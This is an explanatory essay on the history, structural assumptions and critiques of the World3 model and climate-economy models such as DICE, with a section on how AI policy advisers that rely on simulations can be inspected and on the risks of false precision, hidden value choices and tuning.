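# Lessons from disputed world models for AI that advises on long-term policy

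## What world models are and how they came to advise governments

A world model is a computer model that links population, economy, resources and environment for the whole world to trace how a change in one would affect the others over decades. (In machine learning, the phrase means an AI system's internal representation of its surroundings.) The best known is World3. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used it to argue that growth in population and industry would reach its limits within a hundred years if nothing changed. A second family, the integrated assessment models (IAMs) of climate change, links the economy, energy or land use to the climate. Modellers built both kinds to inform policy, and critics have attacked their assumptions ever since. AI systems now advise on the same kind of question, sometimes relying on simulations that outsiders find harder to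 examine than the older models.

### A model with a single stock

Meadows and colleagues define a model as "an ordered set of assumptions about a complex system". A town of 10,000 people is enough to show what such a set contains. The population is a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time. Births and deaths are flows, the yearly additions and subtractions. Let births each year equal 7 per cent of the population and deaths 5 per cent. These percentages are parameters, numbers that the modeller puts in. The calculation is then:

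population next year = population this year + births − deaths

In the first year this gives 10,000 + 700 − 500 = 10,200. World3 updates each of its stocks in the same way.

Feedback arises when a stock influences its own flows. More people have more babies, who grow up and have babies themselves. This is a positive feedback loop, and on its own it produces exponential growth. At 2 per cent a year, the town's population doubles in about 35 years. A larger population also has more deaths, which reduce the population and therefore the number of deaths the next year. This is a negative feedback loop, which counteracts change as a thermostat does.

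So far the death rate has stayed at 5 per cent. A modeller might instead assume that the town's food supply cannot grow and that the death rate rises in proportion to the population. Growth then stops at 14,000 people, where the death rate reaches 7 per cent and equals the birth rate. Both versions start from the same population, birth rate and death rate, but they use different equations for the death rate. The choice of equation is a structural assumption, and so is the choice to include a delay. If the death rate depends on the population twenty years earlier, and the town had held steady at 10,000 until the start, the population passes 14,000 in year 17 and keeps growing for about twenty more years before it declines. Modellers call this overshoot.

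Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches observed data. Any serious model needs it, but here it would do little to show which equation is right. After five years the town has 11,041 people if the death rate is constant and 10,936 if food is limited (with no delay), a gap of about 1 per cent. After a hundred years the figures are about 72,000 and 14,000.

A forecast says what will happen, while a scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, without claiming that they will. Meadows and colleagues said that their graphs were "prediction" only in a very limited sense. They compared them to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will slow, turn and fall, without having the information to say exactly how high it will go. The science writer Brian Hayes, who rebuilt World3 line by line for American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*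 (2012), found it hard to reconcile this disclaimer with the book's blunt statements about the coming century. Those statements are conditional, but the book called a sudden decline the "most probable result" if present trends continued, so a reader who expects them to continue will take this as a forecast.

### From Forrester's sketch to the IPCC's pathways

The method behind World3 came from engineering. Jay Forrester, who had worked on control systems and early computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), moved to its management school in 1956. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their Kentucky appliance plants rose and fell on a three-year cycle. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, Forrester worked through the company's hiring and layoff rules by hand and showed that the rules themselves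 produced the cycle. This was the start of system dynamics, which describes a system as stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops. He later applied it to cities and then to the world.

In 1968 the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei brought together the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials. At its 1970 meeting, Forrester offered to apply computer models to humanity's connected problems, according to *The history of the Club of Rome* (Yusuf, 2026). He sketched a model of the world on the flight home and had a working version, World2, within weeks.

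That October he testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, the paper that grew out of the testimony, Forrester (1971) argued that legislators always use models, because every law rests on a model in somebody's head. He called these mental models "fuzzy, incomplete, and imprecisely stated". People building a computer model, he argued, have to write their assumptions down, where others can examine and dispute them, and the computer then works out the consequences without error. He played down the need for more data, because he thought people already knew most of what they needed about how social systems were built and went wrong in working out what followed from it. He also drew hard advice from his models. Hayes reports that he recommended to a congressional committee less investment in industry and food production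 to slow population growth.

Forrester left the Club's own project to his former student Dennis Meadows, whose team at MIT built World3 with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. Jørgen Randers, one of the book's four authors, recalls in a Club of Rome interview (*Jorgen Randers*, 2025) that members who heard the first presentation of the results in 1971 thought the model missed the problems they cared about. Donella Meadows then rewrote the report for general readers, and the team launched it in Washington in March 1972. Randers thinks the harsh reception there made the book famous.

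Other modellers took on narrower parts of the same problem. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, built models of the world's energy supply, and its large 1981 energy study later received a critical audit. The economist William Nordhaus wrote a hostile review of Forrester's book on World2 in 1973. He turned to climate change and in the early 1990s produced DICE, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model. His work influenced climate policy under several US administrations, according to the New York Times obituary quoted in MIT News' *William Nordhaus Dies; Nobel Winner Influenced Climate Policy*.

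The largest user of such models has been the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Climate scientists needed estimates of future emissions for their own models. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes the history of these scenarios. An expert group drew up four for the first IPCC report in 1990. A special report in 2000 presented forty, from six models, including IIASA's MESSAGE. In 2006 the IPCC handed the work over to researchers, who formed the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) to coordinate it. The database for the IPCC's sixth assessment holds 3,131 scenarios from 191 modelling frameworks, according to the IAMC's *AR6 Scenario Explorer and Database presented by Edward Byers (IIASA)*. For its chapter on long-term emissions pathways, the IPCC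 found that 1,202 had enough information to assess how much warming they implied.

### Two kinds of IAM

Different IAMs are built to answer different questions. Analysts use a benefit-cost IAM, such as DICE, to estimate how much warming is worth preventing, given what prevention costs. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018) explains that such a model is small enough to run in a spreadsheet. Analysts also often use it to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value, in money, of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

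Analysts use a process-based IAM to work out how the world could reach a given target at low cost. The model links separate modules for the economy, energy, land use and climate, so that rising demand for energy, for example, raises fuel prices in one module and dampens economic activity in another. The user sets a limit, which according to the IAMC's *What are IAMs* is often a carbon budget, a cap on total emissions that stands in for a temperature goal. The computer then searches for a mix of power plants, fuels and land use that stays within that limit.

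The results of process-based models depend partly on how much the simulated decision-makers know about the future. In some models they have perfect foresight, so they avoid building a coal plant that is cheap today if a carbon tax would force it to close early. In models that solve each period without looking ahead, they build the plant and bear the loss later. Most process-based models also leave out the economic damage from climate change itself, though Carbon Brief found modellers eager to include it. Models without it can show what a route to 1.5 °C might look like and cost, but not whether the benefits justify that cost.

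### How an AI adviser can rest on a simulation

Governments began using AI well before it could do much of this work. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites a UK report in which 37 per cent of government departments were actively using AI. It also describes researchers who use AI to simulate policies and their effects, and language models that forecast political and economic events. An AI adviser, meaning an AI system that recommends policies, can use a simulation in three ways, which differ greatly in what they allow people to inspect.

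An AI adviser may write an explicit model much like World3, or run an existing integrated assessment model (IAM), and report the results. A reviewer can then, in principle, read the equations, look up each parameter, change an input and run the model again, as Forrester promised, but this takes considerable work. World3 has only about 150 equations, and its code has been public since the 1970s, yet in 2012 Hayes showed American Scientist readers how many subtle decisions were buried among its more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Process-based IAMs are far larger, and *Scenarios* describes them as hard to communicate even among experts. An AI system can write such code much faster than anyone can read it. It may also choose the parameters by its own judgement, in which case a reviewer can see the numbers but not where they came from.

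An adviser may instead simulate people. It instructs many copies of a language model to play farmers, commuters or ministers, announces a fuel tax, and records what they do. A reviewer can read the description of each character, the rules of their interaction and the full transcripts, and can repeat the exercise with different wording to see how much the result changes. But there is no equation for how a simulated farmer's anger depends on the price of diesel, because that relationship lies in the language model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A reviewer can check the simulated response to a fuel tax today against surveys of real farmers, but has no such check for a simulation of farmers in 2060.

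The remaining possibility is that somebody asks the AI system directly whether a policy will work, and it replies with a recommendation or a probability. The reviewer can see the question, the answer and any reasons the system gives, but those reasons may not have produced the answer. Even when a company publishes the weights, none of them is labelled "birth rate" or "discount rate", so the reviewer can only test the system from outside, by rephrasing the question or by scoring past answers on matters since settled. Such advice resembles the mental models that Forrester wanted to replace, because nobody has made its assumptions explicit. Its one advantage over a minister's intuition is that a tester can ask the system the same question a thousand times.

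### Three risks

False precision is stating a result more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence supports. In the town example, a careful analyst who is unsure of the birth rate might run the constant-death-rate version with birth rates of 6.9 and 7.1 per cent, and report a population of between 66,000 and 80,000 after a century. That range reflects doubt about the birth rate but leaves out the possibility that food is limited and the answer is 14,000, because the analyst varied a parameter but not the model's structure.

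A hidden value assumption is an ethical choice treated as a technical setting in a model. The standard example is the discount rate, the yearly rate used to convert future costs and benefits to present values. A loss of $1 million a hundred years from now counts as about $370,000 today at 1 per cent and about $7,600 at 5 per cent, so choosing between those rates partly means deciding how much the people of the next century matter. Averages can also hide such choices. World3 calculates food per head for the whole world, and Meadows and colleagues acknowledged that it does not calculate how unequally people share that food. Two futures with the same average look identical in its graphs even if people starve in only one of them.

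Tuning to a wanted result means choosing inputs, equations or runs because of the answer they give. It can resemble calibration, which adjusts a model until its output matches observed data, but tuning aims for an output that somebody prefers. Tuning need not involve bad faith. *Navigating the political* (van Beek, Oomen and colleagues, 2022) describes a "political calibration" between modellers and policymakers over the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, in which the two groups kept adjusting to each other and lent each other legitimacy. The modellers wanted to stay relevant to policy, which sometimes conflicted with their own sense of what was realistic.

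In many fields events would expose all three faults. A weather forecaster who overstates her confidence finds out within days, but the World3 runs end in 2100, and delays can make even an early check misleading. Meadows and colleagues describe a simulation in which the world begins to phase out the insecticide DDT in 1970. The amount in fish keeps rising for more than ten years and returns to its 1970 level only in 1995. An official who checked the fish in 1980 would have concluded that the policy was failing.

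Scenarios are also hard to refute, because their conditions seldom hold exactly. If growth slows and no collapse follows, the modeller can reply that the warning applied only to unchanged growth. Advice may also alter the outcome. Carbon Brief notes that decision-makers can respond to a model in ways that change the relationships it represents, and Pérez-Ortiz raises the same concern about AI forecasts that bring about what they predict. If a government acts on a warning and avoids the disaster, it cannot find out whether the warning was right.

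## Inside World3: which assumptions produce collapse

World3's projections ran to 2100, so its critics examined the equations rather than wait to see whether the model was right. They wanted to know how much of the projected collapse came from facts about the world and how much from choices the modellers made before the first run.

### Five sectors and the loops that join them

World3 divides the world into population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. In *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026) find two positive feedback loops at the model's core. One drives population, as in the example of the town, and the other drives capital, because factories make the machines for more factories. Five negative loops limit growth: deaths, machinery wearing out, farmland erosion, pollution damage and resource depletion.

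Most links between sectors run through capital. Each year's industrial output goes partly to consumption and partly to investment in industry, services (including health care) and agriculture. When food runs short, a larger share goes to agriculture, leaving less for new factories. Farming also has diminishing returns, since each extra tonne of fertiliser adds less to the harvest than the one before and each new hectare costs more to clear. As ores and fuels are depleted, extracting them takes a growing share of industrial capital, leaving less to produce goods.

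Industry and farming pollute, and pollution shortens lives and makes land less fertile. The environment gradually absorbs the pollution. The modellers expressed the speed of absorption as a half-life, the time needed to clear half the stock, and they assumed that it lengthens as pollution builds up. At constant emissions, the stock settles at a level proportional to the half-life, so doubling the half-life eventually doubles pollution.

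The team also had to set four physical limits that nobody knew. In a review of world modelling's first ten years, Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann (1982), in *Groping in the dark*, list the values for the standard run:

- 3.2 billion hectares of potential farmland, about twice the area then under cultivation
- a maximum yield per hectare of three times the 1970 average
- non-renewable resources equal to 250 times the amount consumed in 1970
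- natural absorption of up to 25 times as much pollution a year as in 1970

Exponential growth would reach even these generous-looking limits quickly. If resource use grew by 4 per cent a year, a stock worth 250 years of present consumption would last about 61 years, and a stock twice as large would last about 78.

### Where the modellers' choices lie

Of World3's 150 or so equations, according to Hayes's count in American Scientist, only 12 are level equations, which keep track of stocks, and 21 are rate equations, which calculate flows. In DYNAMO, the language of the original program, a level equation looks like this:

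V.K = V.J + DT × (IN.JK − OUT.JK)

V is the stock, J is the earlier moment, K is the later one, and DT is the time between them in years. IN and OUT are the yearly flows during that interval. The calculation of the town's population uses the same equation with a step of one year. With a step of half a year, the computer would add half the year's births and subtract half the year's deaths.

Modellers have little freedom in writing the level and rate equations, because people and machines cannot appear from nowhere. They have more freedom in the remaining equations, which number well over a hundred and which Hayes calls auxiliary. These equations determine how strongly one part of the world influences another, and they can take almost any mathematical form. Many also depend on tables of numbers. For example, the model calculates the effect of service capital on population in about a dozen steps,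 one of which uses a table of nine values to convert services per head into health services per head.

Life expectancy shows how much can depend on one such equation. The modellers multiplied together the influences of food, health services, pollution and crowding, then confined the result to between 20 and 80 years. They could have added the influences instead. Suppose, for illustration, that people live 60 years when all is well and that each influence accounts for 15 of those years. If all four deteriorate to 80 per cent of their good level, adding gives a life expectancy of 48 years, while multiplying gives 60 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 25. If health services disappear, adding gives 45 years, while multiplying gives zero, which the lower bound raises to 20.

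Hayes does not say that either rule is incorrect, but the two differ most when several things go wrong together, as they do in World3's collapses. The choice of rule therefore affects how many people die in those collapses, and a reader of the published graphs would have no reason to suspect that anyone had made a choice.

### The standard run and the run with doubled resources

The standard run covers 1900 to 2100 and assumes that the values and policies of 1900 to 1970 continue unchanged. The two positive loops dominate for most of the twentieth century. In the version the team documented in 1974, world population reaches six billion in 2000. Industrial output and food per head peak around 2015, and population peaks at about seven billion in 2030.

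Resource depletion causes the decline because extraction takes up more and more capital, so industry produces less that can be reinvested. Once investment no longer makes up for wear and tear, the capital stock shrinks. Farms then receive less machinery and fertiliser, and health services contract. Food per head falls, the death rate rises, and the population begins to decline about fifteen years after industrial output per head does.

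An obvious objection is that the world may hold far more ore and fuel than the team assumed. In another run, they doubled the initial stock. Extraction costs stay low for longer, and industry grows well past the level at which it declined in the standard run. Emissions grow with it. As pollution accumulates, the environment clears it more slowly, so pollution begins to rise much faster than output. Harvests and life expectancy fall, and this world also collapses, a few decades later than in the standard run. There, depletion had stopped industrial growth before pollution could reach that level.

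Finite limits explain why growth ends in these runs, but not why it ends in a fall, since a population could also level off smoothly below its ceiling. It overshoots if the limit's effects are delayed, as in the town where deaths depended on the population twenty years earlier. If overshoot also lowers the ceiling, as when overworked land erodes, the population has to fall to the new level. World3 contains both delays and limits that can deteriorate.

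The team had built the model to find out which of four "behaviour modes" the world would follow: continuous growth, a smooth approach to a ceiling, overshoot followed by oscillation, or overshoot followed by decline. *Groping in the dark* acknowledges that the probable existence of limits was part of the problem definition from the start, which made the broad conclusions "perhaps, not surprising".

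### The critics of 1973 and the defence from feedback

In his 1973 review, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, Nordhaus complained that World2 had 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships and that none of them came from "actual data or empirical studies". Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the world models, quotes the passage in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018) and objects that Forrester did take his constants from real-world data.

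Nordhaus set out his case more plainly in an interview with the journalist Willem Oltmans, published in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974). He said Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people become richer, although almost every empirical study had found the opposite. He said Forrester had also left out technical progress and prices. Without prices, people in the model went on consuming a scarce material as before, whereas in reality its price would rise and firms would economise, recycle or switch to something else. Nordhaus said that correcting the population assumption alone made the results "absolutely different".

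He was speaking mainly about World2, because the details of World3 were not yet generally available. The objection about population has much less force against World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, because in that model a higher material standard of living lowers the birth rate. The objections about technology and prices apply to both models.

A group at the University of Sussex criticised World3 in the book *Models of doom*, in which Cole examined the data behind the world models. According to Bardi, Cole criticised some of the approximations and found the data insufficient in places, but never claimed that the models had no data. Christopher Freeman, one of the book's editors, summarised the structural objections in *Malthus in, Malthus out*, an article with Pierre-André Julien (Julien and Freeman, 1974). They argued that World3 was too rigid and had too many constants. They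 objected especially to the assumptions that population and capital investment keep growing exponentially and that the feedbacks restraining them act only after very long delays. They also thought that the modellers had concentrated on physical limits and so neglected changes in people's values, which can alter many of the trends.

Other critics objected that World3 lumps unlike things together. It has a single stock of "resources" for coal, iron, diamonds and building stone, and a single stock of pollution for everything from pesticides to reactor waste. This biases the model in both directions. A single resource stock implies that any mineral can replace any other at no cost, which is very optimistic. But it also means that the whole stock runs down together, and World3 has no way for capital or labour to replace minerals in general.

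Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics*, published in *Policy Sciences*. They concentrated on a graph in which Nordhaus had compared World2's link between income and births with figures from real countries. Nordhaus had held food, crowding and pollution constant to draw the model's curve, but these had varied in the real countries, so the two lines did not show the same thing. When Forrester ran the whole model, the relation between income and birth rates broadly matched the historical record.

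Resilience extends this into a general defence. Bardi argues that Nordhaus repeatedly judged equations in isolation, although the output of each depends on all the others. His example is Nordhaus's complaint that doubling both blast furnaces and ore fields in World2 would quadruple the output of pig iron. Nordhaus inferred this from one equation and never showed that the complete model behaved that way.

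The defence answers the criticism based on the birth-rate graph, but not the criticism that the model omits technical progress, because feedback among equations cannot supply a process that none of them contains. To show how much this omission mattered, a critic needed a complete model small enough to solve by hand, both with and without technical progress.

### Four ways to guarantee decline

The World3 team published an updated edition, *Beyond the Limits*, in 1992. In *Lethal Model 2*, published the same year, Nordhaus (1992) describes four "lethal conditions", any of which is enough to end growth permanently in an economy without technical progress. He found all four in World3.

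Two of them concern inputs that he calls essential, meaning that each unit of output requires some minimum amount of them, however plentiful other inputs are. If natural resources are essential and their supply shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year, output eventually shrinks at the same rate. If land is essential and its area is fixed, output eventually stops growing, and income per head falls as fast as the population rises.

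Another condition, which Thomas Malthus described around 1800, is that higher incomes make the population grow faster. Each gain in income then leads to more people, until wages fall back to subsistence. If resources are also essential, the number of people who can live even at subsistence falls towards zero.

The remaining condition concerns pollution. Suppose that every unit of output emits a fixed amount v, that nature removes a fraction α of the accumulated stock each year, and that catastrophe follows if the stock exceeds a threshold P*. The largest output the world can sustain is then

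Y* = α × P* / v

If population grows while output has a fixed ceiling, income per head must fall. Nordhaus applied this reasoning to carbon dioxide, assuming that a doubling of its concentration would be catastrophic and that emissions per unit of output could never fall. Under these assumptions, sustainable emissions were about 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, a quarter above emissions at the time. He added that nobody had shown the assumptions to be realistic.

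The World3 team had defended its conclusions with sensitivity analysis, re-running the model with changed inputs to see how much its results changed. They had doubled the resources, doubled farm output and removed the limits on pollution, and the model world still collapsed. Nordhaus thought these runs proved nothing, because none of them changed the four conditions that had built collapse into the model. Industry still depends on ore after the stock is doubled. Doubling the harvest raises the limit on population only once, and a population growing by 1 per cent a year uses up the gain in 70 years. Removing the pollution limit leaves the limits on land and resources in place.

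### How a little technical progress reverses the result

Nordhaus then built a small growth model and reversed its outcome. Output Y depends on technology H, labour L, resources R, land T and capital K:

Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

The exponents mean that 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.6 per cent, and 1 per cent more resources raises it by 0.1 per cent. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function. Land is fixed, the population grows by 1 per cent a year, and resource use falls by 0.5 per cent a year as the stock runs down. Capital stays in proportion to output, as it does in World3.

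Without technical progress, labour adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 per cent a year to output and shrinking resources subtract 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per cent, which leaves 0.55 per cent. Capital grows along with output and contributes to it in turn, so output grows by 0.55 / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.69 per cent a year. The population grows by 1 per cent a year, so income per head falls by about 0.31 per cent a year, or 27 per cent over a century.

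If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output grows by (0.55 + 1) / 0.8, or about 1.94 per cent, and income per head rises by about 0.94 per cent. After a century people are about two and a half times as rich. Technology must improve by 0.25 per cent a year to keep income per head from falling. Nordhaus puts the historical rate of improvement in developed countries at between 1 and 2 per cent.

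The same formula shows why extra resources make so little difference. Doubling the stock, and with it the yearly supply, immediately raises output by about 9 per cent but leaves the rate of decline at 0.31 per cent a year, so output returns to its original level after about 28 years.

This calculation does not show that World3 is wrong about the future, because besides adding technical progress, Nordhaus assumed that the exponents never change, and his result depends heavily on that assumption. With fixed exponents, however scarce resources become, losing another 1 per cent of them reduces output by only 0.1 per cent, because labour and capital can always replace them. If resources are essential, their exponent rises towards 1 as they become the bottleneck. With an exponent of 1, the break-even rate of progress in his formula rises from 0.25 to 1.5 per cent a year. That is in the middle of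 his historical range, so progress might or might not be fast enough to sustain growth.

Nordhaus accepts most of this. He writes that critics would go too far if they said the pessimistic scenario could not happen, and that even perfect markets could not prevent decline if one of the lethal conditions held: "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it." He concludes that the argument is empirical and depends on how far capital and labour can replace scarce resources and land, how fast technology improves and how population responds to income.

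The economists who commented on his paper largely agreed with him, with some reservations. Robert Stavins pointed out that some living populations do overshoot and collapse. A species that falls below a minimum viable number keeps declining even after hunting stops, and he thought this was happening to the blue whale, protected since 1965. Martin Weitzman asked why informed people disagreed so strongly if the question was empirical. He thought this was because ecologists find a ceiling in every species they study, while economists look at a historical record in which people have repeatedly got past such ceilings. He also noted that a century or so earlier, economists themselves had expected growth to end, and that they might change their minds again.

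### What the modellers conceded and what they did not

Donella Meadows had addressed several of these points ten years earlier, in her answers to a questionnaire printed in *Groping in the dark*. She explained that World3 did contain technology. Its ordinary equations included improvements already under way, such as better medicine, higher crop yields and the mining of poorer ores, which continue for as long as the economy can pay for them. Users could also switch on recycling, solar energy and pollution control in any year they chose. The team left out only inventions that nobody could yet imagine.

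Nordhaus's statement that World3 rules out ongoing technological change is therefore too sweeping, but his argument still holds. In World3, improvements require capital and have fixed ceilings, such as the maximum yield per hectare, and nothing raises productivity year after year without limit. This was deliberate. The team wrote that they chose values that allowed for considerable progress, without assuming that technology could push back physical limits indefinitely.

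The modellers responded to the charge of bad forecasting by repeating their disclaimer about prediction and saying that World3 was meant to identify behaviour modes. But Nordhaus quotes the 1972 book as saying that, without major change, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". The same passage says that the team had made the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case. But their 1974 technical report described the values for the physical limits as an intermediate position between ecological and technological extremes.

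Defending World3 on its behaviour modes alone does not answer Nordhaus's 1992 analysis. In his small model, the mode changes at 0.25 per cent, from endless decline on one side to endless growth on the other. His second example has three equations, for output, births and the labour force. Depending on two coefficients, output per head grows steadily, moves in regular cycles or fluctuates without a pattern. These examples show that a modeller cannot assume a mode is stable, but Nordhaus did not show that World3 is this sensitive. Allen (1975), at the US research institute RAND, had already concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model was for its purpose.

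Donella Meadows reported that the estimates of the physical limits could vary by a factor of ten or more without changing the general conclusions, and she took this as a sign that the conclusions were sound. Nordhaus thought it showed that the conclusions came from the equations, so varying the numbers could not test them. Both can be right about how World3 behaves. Its results are robust to errors in the size of the limits, so their validity depends on the assumption that such limits exist and that technology cannot keep raising them.

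She also named the structural assumptions that she found most dubious among those that could affect the results:

- **A constant ratio of capital to output.** A tenth more factories always produce a tenth more goods, however many there are already.
- **Investment as a residual.** Industry reinvests whatever remains after the other uses of output have taken their share.
- **Labour that hardly matters.** Additional workers generally add little to production.

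Her list overlaps only partly with the critics'. Nordhaus kept the constant ratio of capital to output in his own model and called it an assumption "of little importance". But the two models differ sharply on labour, which is the most important input in his.

She could publish such a list, and Nordhaus could analyze the model in detail, because the team had documented it. They released the equations early and published a full technical account in 1974. Nordhaus, who praised little else about World3, called it extremely carefully documented and said that most models were not. But he had to work out the 1992 changes from a computer program the authors supplied, because they had not published a description of the equations.

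Definitions could be unclear too. *Beyond the Limits* proposed to hold industrial output at $350 per person a year, which it compared to South Korea's level and said could support European standards of comfort. South Korea's national income per head was $7,190. Dennis Meadows explained to Nordhaus that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that this implied an income of about $1,900 in 1990 dollars, still far below European levels, and he could not find consumer goods production anywhere in the model.

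Donella Meadows thought most of the Sussex group's tests were meaningless, but they had revealed features of World3 that its builders had not fully understood. She therefore advised that every model be fully documented and then "given to its strongest ideological enemies for ...".

World3's opponents built their own models, which depended just as much on prior choices. A Latin American team at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina wanted to show that the world could meet everyone's basic needs. They first studied resources and pollution separately and decided that neither was a serious obstacle. They then left both out of the computer model, where output depends only on capital and labour, so no run could end in collapse from either one. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz reported in *Understanding World Models* (1977) that world models gave answers ranging from economic collapse and mass starvation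 in the twenty-first century to universal prosperity.

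## Inside climate-economy models: damages, discounting and whose welfare counts

Nordhaus had accused the World3 team of building collapse into their equations. His own model, DICE, is open to the same scrutiny. It includes the technical progress that he found missing from World3, and it is small enough for a reader to follow the whole calculation. But its policy recommendations depend heavily on two inputs that observation cannot settle: the damage function, which turns a rise in temperature into a loss of economic output, and the discount rate.

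### How DICE finds its best path

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version, DICE-2023. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), prints many of the parameter values beside the equations. The model treats the world as one economy that makes a single good, and it moves forward five years at a time. Each step begins with output:

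Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is capital, L is the number of people and A is productivity, which grows at a rate the modellers set in advance. In 2020 each $1,000 of output released about 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide from industry, and the modellers assume that this figure would fall by about 1.5 per cent a year at first even without climate policy. If policy prevents a fraction μ of emissions, the remaining 1 − μ reaches the atmosphere.

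Land and oceans then absorb part of the carbon dioxide, and in DICE-2023 they absorb a smaller share as emissions accumulate. The rest stays in the air and traps heat. Doubling the concentration warms the planet by 3°C, but only after a delay, because the oceans warm slowly.

Warming of T degrees destroys a fraction Ω of output, and preventing emissions costs a fraction Λ:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

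The first equation gives a loss of 1.4 per cent at 2°C and 3.1 per cent at 3°C. In the second, θ is the cost of eliminating all emissions, about 11 per cent of output in 2020. The exponent makes the first cuts cheaper than the last, so halving emissions in 2020 would have cost only 1.8 per cent of output. The modellers took θ from the results of process-based IAMs, so one family of models supplies an input to the other. They assume that θ falls to 2.7 per cent by 2100.

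The output that remains is (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y. People consume some of it and invest the rest, which adds to the capital available five years later. The computer searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare:

W = sum over all periods of L × U(c) × discount factor

Here c is consumption per head and U is utility, the welfare that one person gets from it. Utility rises more slowly as people grow richer. With the working paper's parameter of 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about a third as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. Along the best path, one more dollar spent on cutting emissions avoids about a dollar of discounted damage. The modellers find the social cost of carbon by calculating how much one more tonne of emissions lowers W and converting that into money.

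On the resulting path, policy prevents 39 per cent of emissions in 2050 and 84 per cent in 2100. The carbon price reaches $115 a tonne by 2050, in 2019 dollars. Warming reaches 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 3.6°C under current policies. The social cost of carbon for 2020 is $50 on the best path and $66 under current policies, because an extra tonne does more harm in a hotter world.

The model gives very little support for choosing 2.6°C over the internationally agreed limit of 2°C. The present value of total consumption over time is $6,659 trillion on the best path and $6,647 trillion if the world stays below 2°C, a difference of less than 0.2 per cent. Barrage and Nordhaus themselves point out that the "wealth hill" is flat at the top. An official might still conclude that economics favours 2.6°C, because the model always returns a single best temperature, even when missing it would make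 little difference.

### Why data cannot settle the damage function

The coefficient 0.003467 has four significant figures, but it comes from adding three estimates. Barrage and Nordhaus surveyed published studies and derived a loss of 1.62 per cent of output at 3°C. They added 1 per cent for tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and 0.5 per cent as a judgement about everything the studies had left out. The studies generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. Dividing the total, 3.12 per cent, by 3² gives the coefficient, which is almost twice the one in the 2016 version of DICE.

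Two numbers in this calculation rest on research, but nobody has observed a world economy at 3°C of warming, let alone 6°C. Economists have good data on how hot years affect harvests and incomes. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, objected that such data cover short periods and small fluctuations, so they cannot show what happens over the decades after a permanent rise of 5°C.

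Martin Weitzman, who had commented on Nordhaus's analysis of World3 twenty years earlier, showed how much room this leaves. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, started from the damage function in the 2008 version of DICE. It gives the share of consumption that survives warming of T degrees:

share left = 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)²]

He then added a steep term:

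share left = 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

At low temperatures the new term is close to zero. Around 6°C it takes over.

| Warming | Loss with the quadratic curve | Loss with Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

At 2°C the two curves differ by about 0.05 percentage points of output. No economist could detect that gap in a record full of recessions, wars and pandemics, so even after 2°C of warming, economists would not know which curve the world was on. The two versions of the town in the first section were just as hard to tell apart after five years.

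Weitzman chose the new numbers for his damage curve so that half of consumption would disappear at 6°C and 99 per cent at 12°C, and he called both temperatures arbitrary. He expected ruin at 12°C because a study of heat stress had found that, at about that level, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure would kill. But he admitted that turning this into a percentage of consumption was guesswork: "All damage functions are made up—especially for extreme situations."

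The guess matters because he put the chance of eventually exceeding 6°C at about 19 per cent if greenhouse gases settled at the equivalent of 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide. At that concentration, his curve gives a 19 per cent chance of losing at least half of consumption, compared with about 0.1 per cent under the quadratic curve.

Nordhaus never meant the quadratic to apply at such temperatures. In the working paper, he and Barrage give the equation what they call a warning label, saying they calibrated it for warming of 1 to 4°C. They consider this range sufficient because their scenarios stay within it for the first hundred years. But those scenarios assume that doubling carbon dioxide causes exactly 3°C of warming. Under that assumption, current policies already lead to 3.6°C by 2100, so warming would pass 4°C if the climate were somewhat more sensitive.

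Economists also disagree about damage at 3°C, where more estimates exist. In *Few and not so far between*, Howard and Sterner (2017) found that earlier surveys had counted some estimates more than once and ignored relevant differences in method, which made damage appear to rise too slowly with temperature. Their preferred damage function raised the social cost of carbon to three or four times the figure from the 2013 version of DICE. But the size of the bias depended greatly on how they treated speculative estimates for warming above 4°C. When Barrage and Nordhaus ran DICE-2023 with a function based on this work, which puts the loss at 3°C at 9 per cent, the social cost of carbon for 2020 rose to $124.

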